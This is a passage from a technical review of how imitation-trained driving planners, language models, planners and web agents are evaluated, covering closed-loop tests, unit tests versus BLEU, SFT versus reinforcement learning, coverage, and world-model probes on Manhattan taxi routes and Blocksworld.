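Multiplying the scores of the two stages matched closed-loop driving better than averaging them did. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because most of the terms are either 0 or 1. A collision in the first four seconds makes the whole eight-second drive a failure, however good the next four are.

Some of the agreement arises because nuPlan's closed-loop score includes checks for many of the same rules. These planners also received exact information about the road and traffic instead of camera images. Cao and colleagues tested LTF, a planner that does use cameras. It scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on generated images of the same situations, but only 44.2 when the car started away from the human's path. The generated images therefore explain little of the drop.

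The second version of NAVSIM uses this two-stage test and adds obeying red lights and driving in the correct direction to the factors that multiply the score. If the human driver broke a rule in the same scene, the benchmark doesn't penalize the planner for breaking it. This avoids penalizing a car for briefly crossing into the opposite lane to get around an obstacle, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can also hide real failures.

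### Resemblance within one family of models

Resemblance to human driving can be a better guide to how well a model drives when the models being compared share the same design. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Waymo trained models of different sizes on about 447,000 hours of human driving. With more computing power for training, the models predicted human driving better, and the number of failures when they drove in 30-second simulations fell along a similar curve. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no such link because those studies compared models with different designs and training objectives.

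The definition of failure partly measures resemblance to the human driver. A run fails if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human did. A car that safely drives much faster than a hesitant human therefore counts as a failure. More computing power also improves both open-loop loss and the failure rate, just as more demonstrations improved both measures for Cowling's robot policies. The result supports using open-loop loss to track progress as a model grows, but it doesn't show that, of two models the same size, the one with the lower loss drives better.

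*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides some support with measures that depend less on the human. With more training data, behavior-cloned planners collided less often, left the road less often and got closer to their goals in simulated scenes they hadn't trained on, though they improved little after about 20,000 training scenes. Planners trained by reinforcement learning also improved with more data. Neither this study nor Waymo's counted running a red light as a failure, so it is unknown whether larger models or more data also make these planners stop at red lights more reliably.

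## Do language models trained on expert answers learn correctness or only form?

In text, as on the road, an output can be close to the expert's and still break a rule. Suppose an expert writes this short program, which decides whether an elevator may carry a load:

```python
def can_lift(load, limit):
    return load <= limit
```

A model copies the expert's program but writes "<" instead of "<=". It has reproduced 50 of the expert's 51 characters, or 98%, counting spaces and the line break. With a limit of 500 kg, both programs accept a load of 400 kg and reject one of 600 kg, but at exactly 500 kg the expert's program accepts the load and the model's rejects it.

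These three checks are *unit tests*, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Researchers used to grade generated programs mostly by their overlap with a reference solution. BLEU, a common overlap score from machine translation, counts the words and short runs of words that two texts share. This score can favor the wrong program. For example, "return limit >= load" is a correct alternative to the expert's second line. Both it and the faulty copy share three of that line's four words (counting the comparison sign as a word), but only the faulty copy also shares a pair of neighboring words, "return load".

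The same thing happens with real model output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that programs that behave differently from the reference often have higher BLEU scores than programs that behave the same. The paper introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *MATCH* (2025). HumanEval's measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes all the tests for a problem. Tests can miss errors too. The faulty copy of the elevator program would pass if the tests included only 400 kg and 600 kg.

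### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which came from ChatGPT. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

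The copies had certainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time, and the fine-tuned one 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT itself matched the first in this respect only 83% of the time. But on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the conversations made the models worse:

| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
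|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Adding more conversations didn't improve the models' programming either, but starting from a larger model did. One imitation answer about machine learning had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but it was completely wrong. The crowd workers would have had trouble noticing such errors without knowing the subject.

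Imitation may teach more than form, since training on the targeted questions closed about a third of the smaller model's gap to ChatGPT and almost two thirds of the larger one's. Style is easier to copy, probably in part because every answer displays it, while a particular fact appears in only a few. Gudibande and colleagues argue that models get most of their knowledge from *pretraining*, the initial training on huge amounts of text. If so, copying answers that rely on knowledge a model lacks may train it to guess.

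*LIMA* (2023) proposes the broader *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. The LIMA model was trained on only 1,000 examples, chosen for their consistent style. According to *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of correctness, since human raters had also liked the models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

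The hypothesis is hard to test because its terms are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters point to three different things: how few examples a model needs, how few of its parameters have to change, and how much a good prompt can do alone. Critics exploit the lack of a definition of "capabilities". If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts before fine-tuning and every time afterwards, supporters can say that it already had the capability, and critics can say that it has just acquired one.

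### Wrong numbers in a well-ordered argument

Researchers can separate form from content by damaging one and leaving the other intact. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, did this with *reasoning traces*, long texts in which a model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes backtracks before answering. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on about 4,600 traces from another model. The table gives its average accuracy on four mathematics tests, in percent:

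| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5 |

Training on traces that ended in a wrong answer helped almost as much as training on correct ones, while training on shuffled traces did not help. The model seems to have learned how to organize its reasoning while still doing its own arithmetic, at least until every digit in the training data was random.

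The order of the steps is more than surface style. Removing words such as "wait" and "but" from the traces hardly mattered. Deleting two thirds of the steps produced a model that used such words 45 times as often as the original but was still less accurate. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content doesn't, which goes a little too far, because a trace with a wrong answer may contain one mistake among many correct steps. On one of the four tests, which has only 30 problems, the gap between training on correct and wrong traces was three problems.

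Training on correct traces doesn't guarantee correct reasoning either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models only on valid solutions to grade-school problems. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation, compared with 31.6% on problems with 23 operations.

### Fine-tuning against outcome-based training

A model can also learn from its own answers instead of an expert's. In *outcome-based training*, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks their final results. Training then makes the answers that pass more likely, however they are worded.

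Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two methods on tasks whose rules change after training. In a card game, the model has to combine four cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt says so. In a navigation task, the model learns to give directions such as "north" and then has to use "left" and "right". An 11-billion-parameter model first received some fine-tuning, and then either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. These are the results under the new rules, in percent (of games won, or of correct steps in navigation):

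| Task | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning clearly damaged the model's ability to follow a changed rule. Reinforcement learning improved performance modestly in the card game, and the gains depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. Performance under the new rules rose by 6 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round.

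*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that much of the failure comes from fine-tuning on a single fixed instruction, which lets the model ignore the instruction's content. In the paper's tests, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning when the instructions varied and the demonstrations included reasoning steps.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many studies stop training too early. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning traces and checked answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little on some other tasks and got worse on others. After eight passes, its scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test, from 44.1% to 63.3% on a graduate-level science test, and from 14.7% to 66.0% on AIME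 2024, a mathematics competition.

They also trained the model on traces from Countdown, a toy arithmetic game. This raised its AIME score to 41.7%, although the traces contained no competition mathematics. Training on the competition-style solutions without the reasoning traces raised it only to 17.0%. So methods such as checking a result and backtracking can carry over from one subject to another and make answers correct more often. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models tended to copy the length of the traces without gaining much accuracy. Training on poor-quality solutions lowered many scores, and training on even the good traces made the models more likely to answer harmful requests.

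Another complaint is that reinforcement learning usually gets more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that it may generate eight answers per problem while fine-tuning gets one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse, but fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, did almost as well. Adding 98,000 answers with wrong final results made the scores equal, perhaps because those answers still contained correct steps. Fine-tuning on a mixture of answers from two models then scored higher than reinforcement learning.

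But the best mixture took 90% of its answers from the model already trained by reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning passed on what reinforcement learning had found and didn't replace it. The form of the answers also affected the scores. One fine-tuned model got 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options where guessing gives about 10%, probably because the grading program couldn't read its answers. Reinforcement learning raised the original model's score on this test from 9.2% to 45.7%, which accounts for about three of the ten points in the average gain.

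Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, look for the cause in the loss itself. If $p$ is the model's probability for the expert's next token, the slope that training follows is

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\nabla p.$$

The factor $1/p$ is 100 for a token to which the model gives a probability of 1%, so an expert's unusual choice of words can have a huge effect on the model. Multiplying each token's loss by $p$ cancels this factor. *RASFT* reports that this raised average mathematics accuracy from 10.7% to 24.2% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average to 13.5% but lowered the scores on four of the six tests. However, with the correction, the model learns very little from a token it gives almost no probability, even when that token is the decisive one.

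### What a fine-tuning score predicts

Developers often fine-tune a model first and then apply reinforcement learning, sometimes with a separate team for each stage. The first team naturally hands over the model with the highest score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models to test whether this is a good choice. The table gives rank correlations between three measurements taken after fine-tuning and the models' performance after reinforcement learning. The models in each column learned from the same collection of solutions, but with different numbers of examples and training passes.

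| Measurement after fine-tuning | Llama 3, 8 billion | Mistral NeMo, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Held-out loss was a useful measure here, unlike in the robot experiments. As with the chess robot, more passes through the same examples could raise both held-out loss and success. But in the language models, the rising loss was a warning of overtraining, which reduced the gains from reinforcement learning. Held-out loss can't fairly compare models trained on different collections, because each collection has its own held-out set. Pass@64 can, and its correlations in that comparison were 0.94 and 0.98, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for single-attempt accuracy.

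The way reinforcement learning works suggests why pass@64 is informative. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. It then weights the answer by

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{average reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}.$$

When reinforcement learning compares a group of answers to the same problem, it has no difference to learn from if every answer is wrong. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while a second solves every problem 10% of the time. The first model averages 50% with one attempt, and its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct, is also 50%, while the second model's pass@64 is 99.9%. Reinforcement learning can improve the second model on every problem, but it can't improve the first, which already solves half of them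 every time and never produces a correct answer to the rest.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how bad demonstrations can be if reinforcement learning follows. They put errors into grade-school mathematics solutions in 360 ways and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each version. Average accuracy was 13.8% when every solution was corrupted and 43.6% when the solutions were correct, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Wrong content reduced this small model's accuracy far more than the 32-billion-parameter model's, perhaps because the small model was worse at arithmetic before fine-tuning. Yet reinforcement learning raised accuracy to about 60%, whichever solutions the models had been fine-tuned on.

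Even eight three-line examples with wrong sums, in the style of "655 + 115 = 26", were enough to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. It then reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when it started from thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% with no fine-tuning. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%. Wrong sums are unlikely to work better than correct ones, so differences of this size may be partly chance. The eight examples did provide a clear layout. Chu and colleagues also found that the model needed this in the card game, where reinforcement learning failed without prior fine-tuning because the model's rambling replies contained no answer that the checker could find.

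Misra and colleagues also report almost no correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. Nearly all their corrupted models ended up within two points of each other, leaving hardly any difference to predict, so this result doesn't contradict the 0.75 and 0.78 above. Reinforcement learning can't repair everything, though. After too much fine-tuning, it couldn't restore the card player's performance under the new rules, which differed from those used in training.

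### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theory of why a low total loss can be a poor guide to later success. They consider a model that gets $N$ attempts at a question and a checker that keeps the best one. In the following example, each question has one correct answer, which the expert always gives:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
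| Probability of the correct answer | 1% for every question | 100% for nine questions in ten, one in ten trillion for the rest |
| Total divergence from the expert | 4.6 nats | 3.0 nats |
| Success with one attempt | 1% | 90% |
| Success with 1,000 attempts | over 99.99% | 90% |

Model B has the lower total divergence, and therefore the lower loss. It is much better with only one attempt, but model A is better with 1,000 because it gives every correct answer a reasonable chance.

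The *coverage profile* measures this. It is the share of the expert's answers whose probability under the model is too low by a factor of $N$ or more:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim P_E}\left[\frac{P_E(y)}{P_\pi(y)}\ge N\right].$$

Lower values are better, despite the metric's name. For $N=1{,}000$, the value is 0 for model A and 10% for model B. The total divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio, so a few extreme values can dominate it.

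The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one answer that the expert sometimes gives. Suppose the expert gives a particular answer 1% of the time. There is a 61% chance that 50 demonstrations will not include it, and maximum likelihood then gives it zero probability, even though the model fails to cover only 1% of what the expert writes.

Long answers cause a similar problem, because small differences at each token add up. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can improve with more demonstrations at a rate that doesn't depend on answer length, even where total divergence grows with length. They also trained small models to find paths through graphs, and found that divergence grew in proportion to the length of the task while coverage stayed about the same. During training, divergence fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted success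 with many attempts better than divergence did.

The main theorem assumes that the expert is among the candidate models, and applying it to a task requires the expert to answer correctly reasonably often. For repeated attempts with a checker, good coverage is provably necessary and sufficient for success in general, although on a particular task a model can succeed with correct answers the expert would never write. The link between coverage and success is less well understood for reinforcement learning. Coverage can't be computed without the expert's probabilities, so pass@k is a useful practical substitute.

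### Combining demonstrations with checked outcomes

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations often makes answers more correct. In *RASFT*, it raised a 7-billion-parameter programming model's score on HumanEval from 20.4% to 66.1%. Some of that gain may come from format, since a program that the grader can't extract fails every test. But format can't easily explain why training on mathematics made Ren and colleagues' model better at science and programming. Imitation can also lower accuracy, even when the expert is stronger. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), training a model to copy a larger model's answers reduced its score on a mathematics test from 87.6% to 83.6%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.6%.

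Current leading models don't rely on imitation alone. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) name GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 among the frontier models and describe reinforcement learning as an important part of how developers train such systems. Reinforcement learning lets a model improve beyond its demonstrations, so the failures of models that only imitate don't limit what language models in general can do.

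Reinforcement learning still stalls on problems the model never solves, but demonstrations can help with these even if the model isn't trained to copy them. Phan and colleagues show the model the beginning of a reference solution as a hint, and reveal more if the model keeps failing. When a hint leads to a better answer, they train the model to give that answer to the original question without the hint. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem alone and a 20% chance with a hint. Eight attempts without hints then have a 0.8% chance of producing at least one success. If four of the eight attempts use hints, the chance rises to 59%.

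*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. If $p$ is now the chance of solving a problem, ordinary reinforcement learning follows $\nabla p$, while this method approximates $\nabla p/p$ by averaging over only the successful attempts. Wu and colleagues remove the same factor, $1/p$, from fine-tuning, where it magnifies an expert's unusual wording. Here it magnifies a rare success regardless of wording. The model still learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails.

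## Can a model predict nearly every next step and still break the task's rules?

A program can check every move in a set of directions through a city, because the street map determines which moves are possible at each junction, whereas mathematics answers are usually checked only at the end. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the street map to test whether a model that almost always predicts a legal next step has also learned the rules behind those steps.

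The researchers computed routes through Manhattan on a map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, starting from public records of taxi rides. Each route became a line of text containing the start, the destination, a compass direction for each move and an end marker. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The models had the same basic design as chatbots but no earlier training, so they learned about Manhattan only from these routes.

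The model trained on shortest routes produced the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. All three models scored 100%, after rounding, on the *next-step test*, which checks whether a model's most probable next move is legal.

### Why the next-step test is too easy

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered all the rules if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every sequence of moves, but a model that comes very close may have learned nothing. Their example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, played until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that picks a column at random, regardless of the board, makes a legal move on more than 99% of possible boards.

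They therefore introduced two stricter tests. *Compression* tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same place. *Distinction* tests whether it tells apart histories that lead to different places.

Suppose a straight two-way street runs from west to east through four junctions, A, B, C and D. A taxi can only go east from A and only west from D, but it can go either way from B or C. Now consider two models:

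- The *straight-ahead model* learned only from drives that never turn back. After "start at A, east", it allows only "east". After "start at C, west", it allows only "west". Each prediction is legal, but both histories end at B, where the map allows both moves. The model fails the compression test.
- The *U-turn model* gives a 90% probability to turning back and 10% to driving on. Turning back is always legal on this street, so the model gets a perfect score on the next-step test. It even passes the compression test, because it allows every continuation after every history. But "start at A, east" ends at B and "start at A, east, east" ends at C. Going east twice more is possible from B and impossible from C, while the model allows it from both. It fails the distinction test.

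No single next move separates B from C, so a test of single moves can't detect the U-turn model's failure.

In the Manhattan tests, a model "allows" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. Distinction has two scores. *Recall* is the share of the map's real differences that the model also makes, and *precision* is the share of the model's differences that are real. The scores, in percent, were:

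| Training routes | Next step | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest on altered maps | 100 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The models trained on shortest routes may have low recall partly because they learned to choose efficient routes. Such a model can correctly give a legal but pointless loop a probability of 1% or less, but the test counts this as a failure to recognize the loop. This explains the compression results less well, because the two histories in each pair also share a destination, so the best continuation is the same after both.

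Random walks probably helped because they include moves that a good driver would never make. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* quotes Vafa making the same point about Othello, where champions' games leave out the bad moves. A model trained on synthetic Othello games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly.

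### A map with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They kept the real junctions and added a new street only when a route couldn't fit the existing streets. For the model trained on random walks, the resulting map had streets that ran east but were labeled "northwest", and streets that crossed over others like flyovers. Random errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to valid routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan.

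To test the practical consequences, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen move with a random legal one, as if the driver had met a closed road. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest on altered maps | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

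A 1% chance of a detour made almost a third of the first model's routes fail. Like the kart that had never been near the edge of the track, this model had no training examples of a taxi leaving the shortest route. The model trained on random walks did much better, although its success rate fell to 51% when three quarters of its moves were replaced by the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability.

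### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the internal activity of the model trained on random walks, so the spaghetti-like map doesn't necessarily mean that the model had learned the wrong map. For 99.6% of junctions, they could read the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. The model also used this information. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at a different junction, the model usually chose the move that would reach the destination from there.

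They attribute the illegal moves to errors in how the model tracks the taxi's location. Its internal patterns for different junctions overlap, so when the signal for the right junction is weak, the signal for a wrong one can override it. This happens mainly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, a situation that almost never occurred in the training routes. Those routes typically started nine moves from the destination, while the trips used to reconstruct the map typically started 32 moves away.

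A model can get a low compression score even when it correctly tracks its location. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories that ended at the same junction. The model's internal activity showed the correct junction after both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, as the continuation led into unfamiliar situations. Moving the destination farther away lengthened the continuations and lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, though the model still located the shared junction correctly.

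Strengthening the signal for the correct junction after every move raised the share of trips without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The remaining errors show that either the model has problems besides losing track of its location or the repair was incomplete. The original diagnosis is better supported for the model trained on shortest routes, because Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of junctions from its activity.

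Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move. The reconstructed map became more consistent, and the compression score reached 0.71. The scores depend somewhat on the 1% threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids this threshold by searching for sequences that make a model break the rules.

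### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a model uses its knowledge on a new task. They trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A program that searches for formulas found a different, nonsensical law in each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when it used a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

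The comparison may be somewhat unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but the path of a light planet around a heavy sun barely depends on it. The orbits may not have contained enough information to predict the force, while the comparison model received the masses directly.

Their Othello results don't have this problem, because the list of moves fully determines the board. Models fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often placed disks wrongly but still got the set of legal next moves right. They tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as similar, just as the U-turn model treats B and C. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, where it helped somewhat. If the model confuses two junctions with the same legal moves, its next move is still legal, and it often recovers its position before the confusion causes an error.

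### Plans that look right

In *classical planning*, a program can check that each action is legal and that the final result is correct. Every action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it is taken, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem, a robot hand stacks blocks. It can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block has nothing on top of it, and it can stack a block only on another block with a clear top.

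Suppose the blue block is on the red one, the green block is on the table, and the goal is to have red on green. Compare an expert's plan with a hypothetical copy:

| Step | Expert's plan | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take blue off red | Take blue off red |
| 2 | Put blue on the table | Stack blue on green |
| 3 | Pick up red | Pick up red |
| 4 | Stack red on green | Stack red on green |

Three of the copy's four actions match the expert's. The one that differs, in step 2, is legal because the hand is holding blue and green is clear. But it leaves blue on top of green, so the copy breaks a precondition in step 4, even though that action matches the expert's. Comparing the plans step by step would place the error in step 2 instead of step 4.

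Several studies have fine-tuned language models on correct plans and run such checks. The table gives the percentage of new problems they solved with one complete plan:

| Study | Model size | Familiar kinds of problem | Longer plans or more blocks | Unfamiliar domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (2024) | 7 billion | 99.3 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Emami and colleagues (2026) | 9 billion | 99.2 | 59 with 6 blocks, 6 with 10 | not tested |
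| Belcamino and colleagues (2026) | 1.7 billion | 82.9 | not tested | 0 |

A *domain* is a set of objects and rules, such as Blocksworld or parcel delivery. These models are far smaller than today's leading models, so the table doesn't show how well the leading ones can plan.

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, distinguish a *valid* plan, which reaches the goal legally, from an *executable* one, which only has to obey the preconditions. They shuffled the rules in the training examples and had the model write out each action's preconditions and effects. With these changes, every plan in the two unfamiliar domains was executable, but still none reached the goal.

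Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, similarly found that in unfamiliar domains their model seldom broke preconditions but tended to wander or repeat itself. Its success in familiar domains also depended on the plans' format. When they removed the time stamps and brackets from the plans and retrained the model, its success in Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4%, though the actions' meaning hadn't changed. Reinforcement learning with a plan checker brought it back to 92%, but didn't help in the unfamiliar domains. Huang and colleagues' version raised the share of valid plans there from 0% to 12.5%.

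Broken rules are more common in other settings. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) found that rule violations were the main cause of failure when larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, planned from a prompt without fine-tuning. Adding small corrected examples of the broken rules to the prompt greatly reduced these errors. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) instead trains models to reason explicitly about preconditions and effects, which produced more valid plans than basic fine-tuning.

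Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, looked for evidence that their models had learned the rules. They stopped a correct plan partway through and compared the probabilities of all possible next actions. Models trained on expert plans ranked every legal action above every illegal one in only 9% of Blocksworld problems, compared with 80% for models trained on random legal actions. Copying an expert teaches a model to give nearly all the probability to one action, so it does little to teach the model to rank the others correctly. Yet a simple classifier could separate legal from illegal actions almost perfectly using the same models' internal activity. Emami and colleagues didn't test whether the models use this information when they plan.

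Training on random data had a drawback that didn't appear in the taxi tests. With ten blocks, models trained on plain random actions broke no rule in 58% of their plans, but none of those models' plans reached the goal. Models trained on expert plans broke no rule in only 10% of their plans, and 6% of their plans reached the goal. The random training plans were at most five steps long, which probably explains part of why the models trained on them failed to reach distant goals.

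### Agents that use websites and software

Language models can also act as *agents* that operate a website or program by clicking and typing. Mind2Web (2023), a collection of recorded website tasks, tests them one step at a time. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) still uses a version of it with screenshots. A step counts as correct if the agent chooses the recorded element and operation, including any typed text. The test shows a part of the page that contains the right element, so the agent doesn't have to scroll to find it.

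Suppose someone records how to buy women's hiking boots in size 38 in six steps: open "Women", choose "Shoes", choose "Hiking", filter by size 38, open the first product, and add it to the cart. One agent matches every step except the filter, where it selects size 36. It scores 83% but buys the wrong size. Another agent would type "women's hiking boots 38" into the search box, which on the real website would lead it to buy the right boots. The evaluator marks the search as wrong, moves to the next recorded page, and marks the agent wrong again when it still tries to search. Only the last two steps match, so this agent scores 33%.

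*GUI-Libra* (2026) explains that, in general, a recording shows one valid action in each situation but not which other actions are valid. Step matching is also open-loop, so it doesn't test what happens after the agent's own actions.

Small error rates also add up over the steps of a task, as they do over the tokens of a program. In its step-by-step tests, *UItron* (2025) counts a task as failed after a single mismatch, and finds that agents differ much more on whole tasks than on single steps. On a live system, an agent can press "back" and try again, so its completion rate may be higher than the share of recordings it matches in full.

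Step matching remains common because it needs no working website. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) points out that it suits models trained on recorded expert actions, since the recordings already contain the right answer for each step. *ElderBench* (2026) makes it more forgiving by recording several people doing the same task and merging their routes into a graph. An agent can switch between these routes and succeeds if it reaches the end, but a good route that nobody recorded still counts as a failure.

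WebArena instead has the agent work on functioning copies of websites and checks whether it completed the task. According to *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026), the best model completed 78% of WebArena's tasks, but success fell to about 20% on crowded professional interfaces that require specialist judgment. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), six models completed an average of 86.1% of ordinary computer tasks, but about 64% when the task also depended on events in a first-person recording of the user's surroundings.

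## Which measurements reveal failures that resemblance hides?

A completion rate shows how often an agent fails, but not at which point, or whether it would fail again on the same task. Take a robot that attempts the ice-cup task in four stages. It lifts the cup in 98% of runs. Once it has lifted the cup, it gets it to the sink 95% of the time. It then pours all the ice into the sink 60% of the time, and after a good pour it puts the cup back upright 97% of the time. These four rates average 87.5%, which sounds respectable, but the robot has to pass every stage:

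$$0.98\times0.95\times0.60\times0.97\approx0.54$$

So it fails in almost half of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is $0.54^5$, or about 5%.

No single measurement catches everything that can go wrong here. The table lists the main ones and what they cost.

| Hidden failure | Measurement that exposes it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends well but breaks a condition on the way | A check of every condition over the whole run | Someone has to write the conditions, and sensors have to record what they refer to |
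| One weak stage among reliable ones | Success at each stage, given that the run passed the previous one | Stage definitions, and on real robots often a person to mark the stages |
| The run passes, but only just | Temporal-logic robustness | Continuous measurements of distances, angles or times |
| The policy works only from familiar situations | Matched runs from normal and altered starts | At least twice as many runs |
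| The policy succeeds on some tries and fails on others | Success on every one of $k$ tries | $k$ or more runs of every task |
| A run is going wrong while the robot is in use | An alarm during the run | Successful runs for calibration, and false alarms |

All of these need the policy to act, which is why scores that need only recordings, such as Critical Interval MSE, remain attractive.

### Checking the whole run

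Suppose the ice-cup robot puts the cup back as reliably after a bad pour as after a good one. A checker that tests only for an upright cup on the table would then give a success rate of 90%. Also requiring all the ice to be in the sink would lower the rate to 54%.

*Control Under Compression* (2026) uses this more complete kind of checker for software agents that work with tools such as a calendar, email and file search. The checker examines the final state, the tools and inputs the agent used, whether it followed the rules, and how it stopped. Unlike step matching, it accepts any valid route, but it fails a run if the agent reaches the right answer through a forbidden side effect.

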